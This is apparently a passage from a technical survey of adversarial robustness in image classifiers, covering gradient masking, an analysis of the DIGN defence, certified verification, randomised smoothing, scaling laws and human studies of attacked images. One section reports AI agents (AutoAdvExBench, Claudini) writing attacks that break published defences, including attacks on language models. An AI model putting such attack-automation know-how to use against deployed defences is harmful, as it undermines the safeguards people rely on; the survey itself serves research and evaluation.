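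The k-winners-take-all defence masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a small change to the picture can change which values are kept. Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss stayed almost constant over tiny distances and then jumped. The gradient describes only the flat stretch around the current point, so PGD with 400 steps made no steady progress and seemed to find its few adversarial examples by luck. Tramèr and colleagues then estimated the average slope around each picture from 20,000 random perturbations, which smooths out the jumps, and 100 steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The leaderboard network whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under repeated runs of Square Attack uses the same defence. The two final figures differ partly because they come from different networks.

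RobustBench flags AutoAttack's results as potentially unreliable for the neural-ODE and k-winners networks but not for the MeanSparse networks, evidently because a loss of two or three points is harder to notice than one of seven or more.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- A single-step attack does better than a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
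- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Increasing the budget does not make the attack more successful.

They warn that the list may not catch every case. Tramèr and colleagues also looked for other oddities. Against Mixup inference, the developers' adaptive attack did little better than one that ignored the defence. Another defence appeared to beat the best adversarially trained network without using adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues considered this unlikely, and the defence's accuracy under attack eventually fell to 0%.

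Some of these checks are easy to automate. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that screens networks for masking before the main attacks. One of its tests applies a threshold of 0.15 to the discrepancy between white-box and black-box attacks. The tool's developers tried it on ten RobustBench networks.

### A claim of about 75.8%

*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, November 2026) reported 75.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive attack and 82.31% on clean images. The network has only 6.2 million weights and needed no added images. The network of Wang and colleagues reaches 70.69% with more than 40 times as many weights and 50 million synthetic images. A result this different from earlier ones is a reason to examine the attacks closely.

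DIGN starts from a small network trained with TRADES, which has 46.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. Ye and colleagues freeze its weights and insert small trainable functions before its ReLU units. They train these functions on attacked pictures with added random noise, which stays on at test time. The noise has a typical size of 0.1 per value, about three times the attacker's budget. After training, they add 50 passes of an edge-preserving smoothing filter.

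| Attack on the full defence | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, exact gradients | 79.57% |
| PGD on the margin loss, 100 steps | 78.26% |
| AutoAttack, version for randomised networks | 76.11% |
| BPDA, 20 steps | 75.81% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 75.69% |

Two of these comparisons are warning signs. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than PGD with exact gradients by 3.88 points. This gap is below a 15-point threshold, but on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD did better than Square Attack. The BPDA attack leaves out the noise and treats the filter as the identity function on the backward pass, yet its approximate gradient did more damage than the exact one in the same number of steps.

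The random noise is a further problem. Before adding the filter, Ye and colleagues computed gradients for the same picture under different noise and found them almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.00095. For a network with noise but without the new functions, the average was 0.43. They present this divergence as part of how the defence works, and show that the squared error of a gradient averaged over K noise samples falls as 1/K.

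Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many samples an attacker needs. If all the gradients have about the same length, the useful part they have in common makes up 0.00095 of the squared length, so the squared length of the random part of a single gradient is about 1,050 times that of the useful part. Averaging over K samples reduces this ratio to 1,050/K. With K = 30, the random part is still about six times as long as the useful part, and the two become equal at roughly 1,050 samples. PGD can make some progress with noisier gradients than this, because errors partly cancel over many steps, but 30 samples are few for such a network. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 perturbations per step against k-winners-take-all.

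The effect of extra samples supports the same conclusion. Without the filter, accuracy under PGD fell from 74.90% with 5 samples to 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30, and was still falling. With the filter, it fell only from 80.49% to 79.67%. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the filter makes the defence more stable. But the exact gradient through 50 filter passes produced a weaker attack than a gradient that ignored the filter, so accuracy may have levelled off because averaging more poor gradients does little to strengthen the attack.

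Without the test-time noise, the unfiltered version has 37.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost ten points less than the original TRADES network. The new functions therefore have not made the underlying network more robust, and the gain depends on the noise. Some of that gain may be real, since a single altered picture has to work across many noise draws. The results under BPDA, AutoAttack and Square Attack are also within half a point of each other, which counts in the defence's favour. However, Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks that compare scores, like Square Attack, do poorly against randomised defences, because noise can hide the small improvements these attacks rely on.

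The obvious next test is BPDA with the noise left on and at least a thousand samples per step, followed by targeted losses, several restarts and pictures transferred from the TRADES network. Until someone runs these tests, 75.69% is a valid but probably loose upper bound for pictures that get one try.

### Automating adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. That is still a good reason not to rely on a fixed set of attacks. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an AI agent could automate them, since an agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it.

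Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested such agents on 51 implementations of published defences and on 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives the code and 1,000 pictures, and it succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. The work has four stages, and the best agent in the first version of the study, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost defences at each one:

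| Stage | Published defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on a picture | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with a single step | 13 |
| Attack it with many steps | 11 |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary software engineering. No agent beat any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions missing from that version. But they also failed where a defence required an adaptive attack. One agent invented a gradient for an operation that had none, and the invented gradient only added up the pixels. When a defence had obfuscated gradients and the multi-step attack stalled, the agent never found the right fix.

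Four months later, the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 alone beat 30% of the published defences and that several agents together beat 37%. Together, the agents beat 87% of the simplified defences. These results disprove the strongest reading of "cannot be automated", though the 37% figure may overstate by how much, because ordinary gradient-free attacks are enough to beat many defences. The results also come from mid-2025 models, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. In related work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote new white-box attack algorithms that outperformed carefully tuned existing ones.

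The benchmark's rule for success also limits what it can measure about adversarially trained networks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy, and an agent would have to push it below half of that, 43.57%, to succeed. The best known attack leaves 44.00%, so an agent that matched every human attack on this network would still fail. The correction to MeanSparse would not count as a success either, because that network counts as beaten only below 46.80%.

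## Proofs of robustness and how close attacks come to the truth

Attacks alone cannot show how far a network's measured accuracy lies above its robust accuracy. That takes a bound from below, which comes from certificates, the proofs that no allowed change to a picture alters the answer. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. Let cᵢ be 1 if the network classifies picture i correctly and a verifier has certified the answer, and 0 otherwise. Since attacks bound robust accuracy from above,

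certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

If a verifier certifies 600 of 1,000 test pictures and an attack fools the network on 300, robust accuracy on those pictures is between 60% and 70%, and 100 pictures remain undecided. A certified picture counts only if the network also classifies it correctly because, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out, a certificate shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct.

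### Bounds for a network with two hidden units

A made-up network with two inputs shows how verifiers work. Let d₁ and d₂ be the attacker's changes to the inputs as fractions of the budget, so that each lies between −1 and 1. Two ReLU units compute

h₁ = max(0, d₁ + d₂) and h₂ = max(0, d₁ − d₂),

and the margin of the correct class is 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. The picture is safe if the margin stays positive for every allowed change.

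Interval bound propagation carries lower and upper bounds on each quantity through the network. Both d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and the margin is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is valid but too pessimistic to prove robustness. It allows h₁ and h₂ to equal 2 at the same time, which is impossible because the first requires d₂ = 1 and the second requires d₂ = −1.

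Linear bound propagation keeps part of it by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. For any s between −2 and 2, the line (s + 2)/2 is never below max(0, s). Therefore

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (d₁ + d₂ + 2)/2 + (d₁ − d₂ + 2)/2 = d₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Here d₂ cancels out, and the margin is at least −0.5. That is a better bound but still not a proof.

An exact verifier splits the problem into cases by which units are on. If the first unit is off, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. If the first unit is on, the linear bound for the second still allows a margin of −0.5, so the verifier splits again. If both units are on, h₁ + h₂ = 2d₁, which is at most 2. If only the first is on, the sum is also at most 2. So the margin is never below 0.5, and the picture is safe. Linear bounds would have been enough to prove this if the margin had started above 3, and interval bounds if it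 had started above 4.

Interval and linear methods on their own are incomplete, meaning that they may leave a picture undecided. A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a harmful change. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built one on a standard method for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a unit with input s between l (negative) and u (positive), they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and require

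h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ s − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces h to equal 0, and setting a = 1 forces h to equal s. If a may also take fractional values, these conditions reduce to the linear bound. *Reluplex* uses a different kind of search, based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Here, the conditions are that the change to the input fits the budget and that the network's answer is wrong.

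### MNIST networks whose robust accuracy is known exactly

For several networks, Tjeng and colleagues either found an adversarial example for each of the 10,000 MNIST test images or proved that none existed within the perturbation budget. This took about ten hours per network on eight processors. One was a small adversarially trained network with 400 ReLU units. The others came from certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss that an attack finds. These had 4,804 units each, and a separate network was trained for each budget.

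| Training | Budget | Accuracy left by PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0.71 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| Certified | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| Certified | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| Certified | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

The adversarially trained network misclassified 402 unaltered images, and an attacker could make it misclassify another 572. PGD missed 71 of those 572, or about one in eight. On the network with a budget of 0.4, PGD missed 976 of 2,285, or 43%.

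PGD nearly always succeeded when the smallest harmful change was far below the budget, and its success rate dropped sharply as that change approached the budget. Tjeng and colleagues attribute the drop to fewer starting points leading to a harmful change. They add that this suggests networks could be made to look robust without being robust, by training them so that their smallest harmful changes lie just inside the budget. All of these comparisons are with PGD, and stronger attacks would probably have found some of the failures it missed.

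They also came close to finding the exact robust accuracy of a certifiably trained CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units. At 8/255, it lies between 22.40% and 22.71%, and the network's accuracy under PGD was 23.48%.

### Provably smallest perturbations

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the size of the changes an attack found with the smallest changes that would work. They trained two tiny MNIST networks with 24 units per layer, one normally and one with the method of Mądry and colleagues. For each of ten images and each of its nine wrong classes, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, then used the *Reluplex* verifier to check whether a smaller change would also work. By repeatedly narrowing the range, they found the smallest harmful ℓ∞ change to within 0.001.

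The verifier finished on both networks in 35 of the 90 cases. Across these, adversarial training raised the average smallest change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because the verifier proved that no smaller changes exist, no future attack can undo that gain on these cases. In 7 of the 35, however, adversarial training reduced the smallest change, by 12.8% on average.

On average, the attack's changes were about 12% larger than necessary on the ordinary network and 11% larger on the adversarially trained one. If adversarial training had worked mainly by making this kind of attack miss smaller changes, the second figure should have been much higher. In many cases, though, the smallest possible change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled on a worse solution. Random restarts helped little, but a small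 initial step towards the known best solution was enough for the attack to reach it.

### Why large adversarially trained networks resist proof

The time an exact proof takes depends mostly on how many units are undecided, meaning they could be either on or off within the perturbation budget. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of the same design at a budget of 0.1. The certifiably trained network averaged 121 undecided units and 3.5 seconds per image, while the adversarially trained one averaged 546 units and 136 seconds. Even with up to 20 minutes per image, the verifier could only place the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy between 92.79% and 95.79%.

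Faster incomplete methods compute bounds that widen with each layer, and in a deep network these bounds soon become too wide to rule out a wrong answer. Adversarial training does not prevent this, since it only lowers the loss at the points that PGD reaches.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) shows how far proofs can fall short of attack results on CIFAR-10. A seven-layer network trained against PGD at 8/255 kept 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a modern verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, certified none of the first 500 test images. At 2/255, a similar network kept 73.26% under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 1.2%. These networks are far smaller than the WideResNets at the top of the leaderboard.

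A network with a certified accuracy of 0% may still be robust. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, since a network may be hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it, and a linear classifier is easy to certify even if tiny changes fool it. For the 400-unit network above, an earlier, incomplete verifier had certified 84.59% of the test images, but the exact share of robust images is 90.26%, so 567 images were safe but uncertified.

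In another experiment, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest weights of an MNIST network to zero, 80% of them in the first layer and 25% in the second. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.04 points, and the upper bound on robust accuracy fell from 85.64% to 84.97%. Certified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%, because the verifier ran out of time on far fewer images. Most of the original network's missing certificates were probably due to the difficulty of the calculation.

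### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's units. It turns any classifier into a new one that adds Gaussian noise of typical size σ to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can change only a few of the votes. If the leading class wins a share of at least p, with p above one half, then no change of ℓ2 size below

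R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

alters the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25, a share of 84.1% gives a radius of 0.25, and a share of 99% gives 0.58.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the verifier uses a cautious lower limit estimated from a sample. Jung and Szyller used 10,000 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 picture and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. Even getting the same label for every copy then shows only that p is at least 99.93%, which limits the radius to about 0.80. Ten times as many copies would raise the maximum radius to only about 0.95.

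This radius is too small for the usual ℓ∞ budget, because changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of 1.74. More noise would increase the radius but also hide more of the picture and lower accuracy. The certificate also applies only to the voting classifier, so a certificate obtained by smoothing an adversarially trained network is little evidence of how robust that network is without noise.

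A network certified against small ℓ2 changes can still be vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes a network with 70.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 21.0%. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends certificates to networks with a billion weights, but its largest CIFAR-10 radius, 108/255, is about a quarter of 1.74, the maximum ℓ2 size of an ℓ∞ change of 8/255.

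### The best certified results at 8/255

To get useful ℓ∞ certificates at 8/255, developers have to train for them. The main approach adds interval bounds to the training loss, which teaches the network to keep those bounds narrow. A second approach limits how fast the scores can change. Suppose that no score can change by more than L times the largest change to any input value. The correct score can then fall by at most Lε while another rises by at most Lε, so the answer is safe up to

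ε = (highest score − second-highest score) / (2L).

L is the network's Lipschitz constant. With L = 1, a gap of more than 16/255 between the two scores certifies a picture at 8/255, and the verifier has to run the network only once. For ordinary networks, the easily computed upper bounds on L are so high that the certified radius is tiny. SortNet is designed to have L = 1 for ℓ∞ changes. A certificate requires the bound to hold everywhere. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) enforces its bound only at sampled points and therefore does not call the resulting robustness certified.

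| CIFAR-10 network, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiably trained network, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| CC-Dist, 2026 (average of six runs) | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet with synthetic images, 2023 | 54.75% | – | 41.78% |
| First place on RobustBench, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

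The first row comes from the RobustBench leaderboard. At most 40 of the 10,000 test pictures are neither proved robust nor successfully attacked, so the robust accuracy of the network in that row is known to within 0.4 points. CC-Dist is De Palma's method, and AD-CERT comes from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). Both methods train a certifiable network to imitate an adversarially trained one.

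AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks in Melis and colleagues' comparison, but the original SortNet scores higher, at 40.39%. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, had already raised SortNet to 41.78% by adding ten million synthetic images. Neither of the 2026 methods reaches that figure.

A better verifier would hardly improve the ReLU networks' results. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on what complete verification could certify, which leaves AD-CERT only 0.85 points to gain. Higher certified accuracy will have to come from more robust networks. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this budget.

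The best accuracy under attack is 31.93 points above the best certified accuracy, but the two figures describe different networks, so the gap is not a range of uncertainty for either one. The leaderboard's top network classifies more pictures correctly under AutoAttack than SortNet does without any attack. The top network has no listed certificate, so no listed proof limits how far its true robust accuracy could lie below 73.71%.

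### Are the attacks nearly optimal?

On CIFAR-10 networks trained for certificates at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack is less than 1.5 points above what a verifier can certify, so it is close to the true robust accuracy. PGD was within 0.71 points of the true value on the small adversarially trained MNIST network. Very different attacks agree on an accuracy near 44% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which suggests that this figure is also close, though nobody can verify that network. The gap is wider at 2/255, where De Palma's CC-Dist networks keep 70.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on average but have only 64.43% certified. AutoAttack may have missed some adversarial examples, or the verifier may have failed to prove robustness that exists.

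Networks that allow proofs are also not a random sample. Small errors in distance can matter too. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network falls from 87.14% accuracy without an attack to 44.04% at 8/255, or about 5.4 points per 1/255. If an attack always needed changes 12% larger than necessary, as the Carlini-Wagner attack did on average in the MNIST experiment, it would overstate robust accuracy at 8/255 by roughly 5 points. That estimate is probably too high for AutoAttack, which keeps the best result from many runs. Still, Carlini, Katz and colleagues found that when their attack did badly against one wrong class, it often did badly against others too, so targeting nine classes provides less independent evidence than it seems to.

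Attacks may also miss more on more robust networks. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) suggests that even weak attacks may be almost optimal on its CIFAR-10 networks because those networks are less robust than its others. Tjeng and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST, where PGD succeeded less often on networks trained for larger budgets, even when the smallest harmful changes were the same size.

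If a plain adversarially trained network has withstood years of varied attacks, its measured robust accuracy therefore seems unlikely to be tens of points too high, though an overestimate of a few points is quite possible. The evidence is weaker for the current record-holding networks, since they are more robust and fewer people have attacked them.

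## The predicted plateau near 90% and images that change their meaning

Better attacks and proofs would show how robust existing networks are, but not how robust a larger network trained the same way could become. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict this with scaling laws, which are formulas that estimate a network's loss from its size and training data. They then asked people to classify the images that had fooled their best network.

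### A loss formula for adversarial training

They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came in seven grades of quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic images with those of real ones. The FIDs ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65, and zero would mean a perfect match. Each network saw almost every image only once, so the fit reflects the value of new data.

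These experiments took a lot of compute because each training step requires the equivalent of 27 forward passes through the network, nine times as much as an ordinary step. The ten PGD steps take 20 of these passes, scoring the clean image takes one, and computing the TRADES loss and its gradient takes six.

With the fitted constants filled in, the main formula is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B′ / D^0.23 + E′,

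where B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) and E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16.

L is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. E′ depends only on image quality, so increasing N and D does not reduce it. It is 0.48 even with perfect synthetic images.

A second fit converts loss into accuracy:

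accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network had 366 million weights, was trained on 500 million images with an FID of about 1.65, and kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. For this network, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which corresponds to 73.7% accuracy under PGD. This is about a point too low, since accuracy is usually about one point higher under PGD than under AutoAttack.

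Model size and data together contribute only 0.134 of that loss. Halving their contribution would take about 18 times as many weights and 20 times as many images, and therefore more than 360 times as much computation. This would raise accuracy by about five points.

### Where the 90% comes from

As N and D grow without limit, only the constant term remains. The table gives the corresponding accuracy for several versions of the fit.

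| Fit | Synthetic images | Constant term | Accuracy at the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main formula | Best existing generator | 0.56 | 83.8% |
| Main formula | Perfect | 0.48 | 89.8% |
| Main formula, including small networks with large datasets | Perfect | 0.49 | 89.0% |
| Alternative formula, in which poor images limit the benefit of more data | Perfect | 0.52 | 86.8% |

The predicted plateau near 90% therefore depends on image generators that do not exist yet. With the best generator in the study, the same formula predicts a plateau about six points lower.

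Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That would occupy 25,000 high-end graphics processors for about 3,000 years, and is roughly 700 million times the computation used to train their best network. With the published constants, however, predicted accuracy is about 88.7% at 10^30 operations and never reaches the 90.46% they estimate for people, so 10^30 is better read as the computation needed to come close to human performance.

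### How far to trust the extrapolation

The formula works well for short extrapolations. It predicted the losses of networks trained on two grades of images that were not used to fit it. It also implied that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same amount, then beat it by about a percentage point.

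The plateau is much less certain because the formula assumes that one exists. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, with no constant term, to the lowest loss at each level of computation. At 10^25 operations, about 7,000 times the computation used to train their best network, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50 with images of existing quality, while the main formula predicts 0.61. These losses correspond to 88.3% and 80.0% accuracy. They describe the approaches as broadly in agreement, but an eight-point difference at that scale leaves the height of any plateau very uncertain. The conversion from loss to accuracy is also an extrapolation, since it was fitted to networks with losses above about 0.7.

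All the networks were also WideResNets trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. The vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained to 74.97% has a different architecture, and its plateau, if it has one, could be higher or lower.

The finding that robustness improves slowly with scale has more support than the exact plateau. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) had already reported that larger adversarially trained networks did not become proportionately more robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares two authors with the 2024 work, still describes scaling up existing adversarial training as highly inefficient.

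Results on text classifiers are more favourable to scale. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation it took to reduce the success rate of a gradient-based attack to 10% or less. On a spam-filtering task, the computation needed grew with model size with an exponent of about 0.6, so larger models needed less relative to their size. When the training used a weaker attack that tried random tokens, no model of any size reached the target. The study used a target that most of its models could reach, so it doesn't show whether accuracy would level off below 100%.

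### People on the images that fooled the best network

A constant term could reflect a flaw in the formula or a real property of the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. The network's clean accuracy of 93.68% implies that it misclassified about 632 of them even without an attack.

Three members of the research team sorted the attacked images into the ten classes and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. They then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4, used as a fourth rater, classified 1,160 of the attacked images correctly, or 44%. The three human raters averaged about 64% on the attacked images, roughly a quarter below their accuracy on the clean versions.

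An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same label as the network instead of the original one. One picture labelled "horse", for example, looked like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

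Attacks during training can have the same effect. After the ten-step PGD attack used in training, the horse already looked like something between a horse and a dog, but its training label would still have been "horse". The network may therefore learn wrong answers from some of its training data.

### Reworking the percentages

To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. They then added the average number of remaining images that the raters got right.

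| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 images, without the invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 7,371 correct, 73.71% | 7,371 correct, 79.49% |
| Network plus average person | 9,046 correct, 90.46% | 8,945 correct, 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid images raises the network's score by almost six points and the estimate for human raters by six, so the gap between them does not narrow.

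The invalid images are 7.27% of the test set, so on their own they would explain a ceiling of about 93%, not 90%. The raters' other errors were on images that counted as valid. The raters also misclassified more than one in ten of the clean versions, so some of these images were hard to classify even before the attack.

The three raters are a small sample from one research team, and they knew the images had been attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters and have published some of the images as an online quiz. The assumption that people would read the other 7,371 images correctly matters more. If people misread 5% of those, the human estimate would fall from 90.46% to 86.8%. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper bound on average human performance.

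They take the match between the two figures near 90% as support for the predicted plateau. But the plateau concerns future networks, each facing attacks designed for it, whereas the raters saw images designed to fool one particular network. Attacks on a more robust network would produce different images, which people might find harder or easier. The fits also range from 86.8% to 89.8%, and the human figure depends on an untested assumption, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

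### Attacks that work on people

Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system, so the human study tested only how well attacks on a network transfer to people. A transfer attack like this would count as a weak black-box attack on a network.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet pictures to change the answers of adversarially trained networks, then showed each picture to people for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. When the alterations were designed to suggest a particular wrong animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Pictures altered using ordinary networks had almost no effect. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds,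 made little difference.

That budget is large for the field. Gaziv and colleagues note that attack studies typically use 3 or less, though two natural images are usually about 130 apart. A budget of 30 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture changes each value by about 20/255, two and a half times the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. The experiment therefore gives no human accuracy for CIFAR-10. It does show that people are far less stable than the usual comparison with networks implies, and that 90% may overstate human robustness to attacks designed for people. People were still more robust than the networks, needing about twice as large a change for the same disruption, even though the comparison used a separately trained copy of the attacked network.

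Some successful attacks within the standard budget of 8/255 also seemed to change what people saw. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) attacked a CIFAR-100 defence that combines answers from many layers of a network. A lecture audience mostly agreed with the network that an altered image of a house showed a road and that an altered image of the sea showed a mountain. This evidence covers only two images, and the audience chose from a short list of classes.

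The same note describes another group's attack that accidentally exceeded the limit of 8/255. Each of its 20 rounds started from the previous round's altered picture and changed it by up to another 8/255, so the total change could reach 160/255. The near-zero accuracy it produced therefore does not measure how well the defence works at 8/255. Fort measured an accuracy of more than 20% with an attack that stayed within the limit, although he also used a stronger version of the defence.

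### Networks that ignore real changes

Robust accuracy uses the original label, so a network that still outputs "horse" after the picture has changed to show a dog is scored as correct. Invalid images therefore do not cap the measured score, and a network could exceed 90% if its predictions stayed the same when images changed in ways that matter to people.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this failure on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). To alter a digit automatically, they searched slightly shifted and rotated images of other digits for the closest match, then used that match to change the original within the budget. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatically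 altered images and 88% of the handmade ones.

When changes within a budget of 0.3 made people see a different digit, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues never did. Only 21 of the 100 images altered at that budget met the 70% rule, so these percentages rest on a small sample. But the pattern held across a series of networks, where those trained against larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even training at budgets below 0.1 lowered agreement below that of a network with no adversarial training.

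A certificate does not prevent this failure. One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade images it agreed with them on 12%, which is about chance. The proof correctly guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same, even for images whose correct label had changed.

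Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the distance measure. Some pictures become a different digit after a small change, while others keep their meaning after a much larger one, so any single limit on the size of the change is too large for the first group or too small for the second. A distance that always matched human judgement would solve this, but finding one is as hard as classifying perfectly, because anyone who had it could label each new picture by its nearest labelled example.

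The dataset also favors excessively insensitive networks. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST even after changes of up to 0.4, but it does not define an 8. A network that relies on such a feature can score well both on the test set and under attack. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but networks trained this way against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

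The MNIST budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the failure may be milder on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues did not search for images that change people's answers but not the network's, so they give no estimate of how often this happens. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies a separate problem, in which changes too large for any standard budget leave a network's answer the same. The paper describes it as an open question whether robustness to small changes helps against these larger ones.

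### Do robust networks see what people see?

The images that fooled both people and the best network suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on features that people also use. Other experiments also suggest this. McDonald and colleagues attacked models that answer questions about pictures, trying to make them call a football a cube. The successful attack on a model without adversarial training looked like noise and left the ball round, while the attack on a heavily adversarially trained model made the ball look like a cube. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) changed images as much as possible while keeping a network's response the same. People recognised the resulting images more often when the network had been trained against ℓ2 attacks than when it was an ordinary one.

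This similarity has limits. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network gave some class a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times to estimate the number of independent directions in which such images vary. For an ordinary network the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Across 18 networks, the number fell as robust accuracy rose, but was still about 250 for the most robust. Most of the images looked like noise to people, and only a few classes in the most robust networks produced recognisable animals.

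They conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until they stop accepting so many meaningless images. The correlation is consistent with that but doesn't establish it. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to test images they classify correctly, so a fixed 90% threshold is stricter for them and may account for part of the drop.

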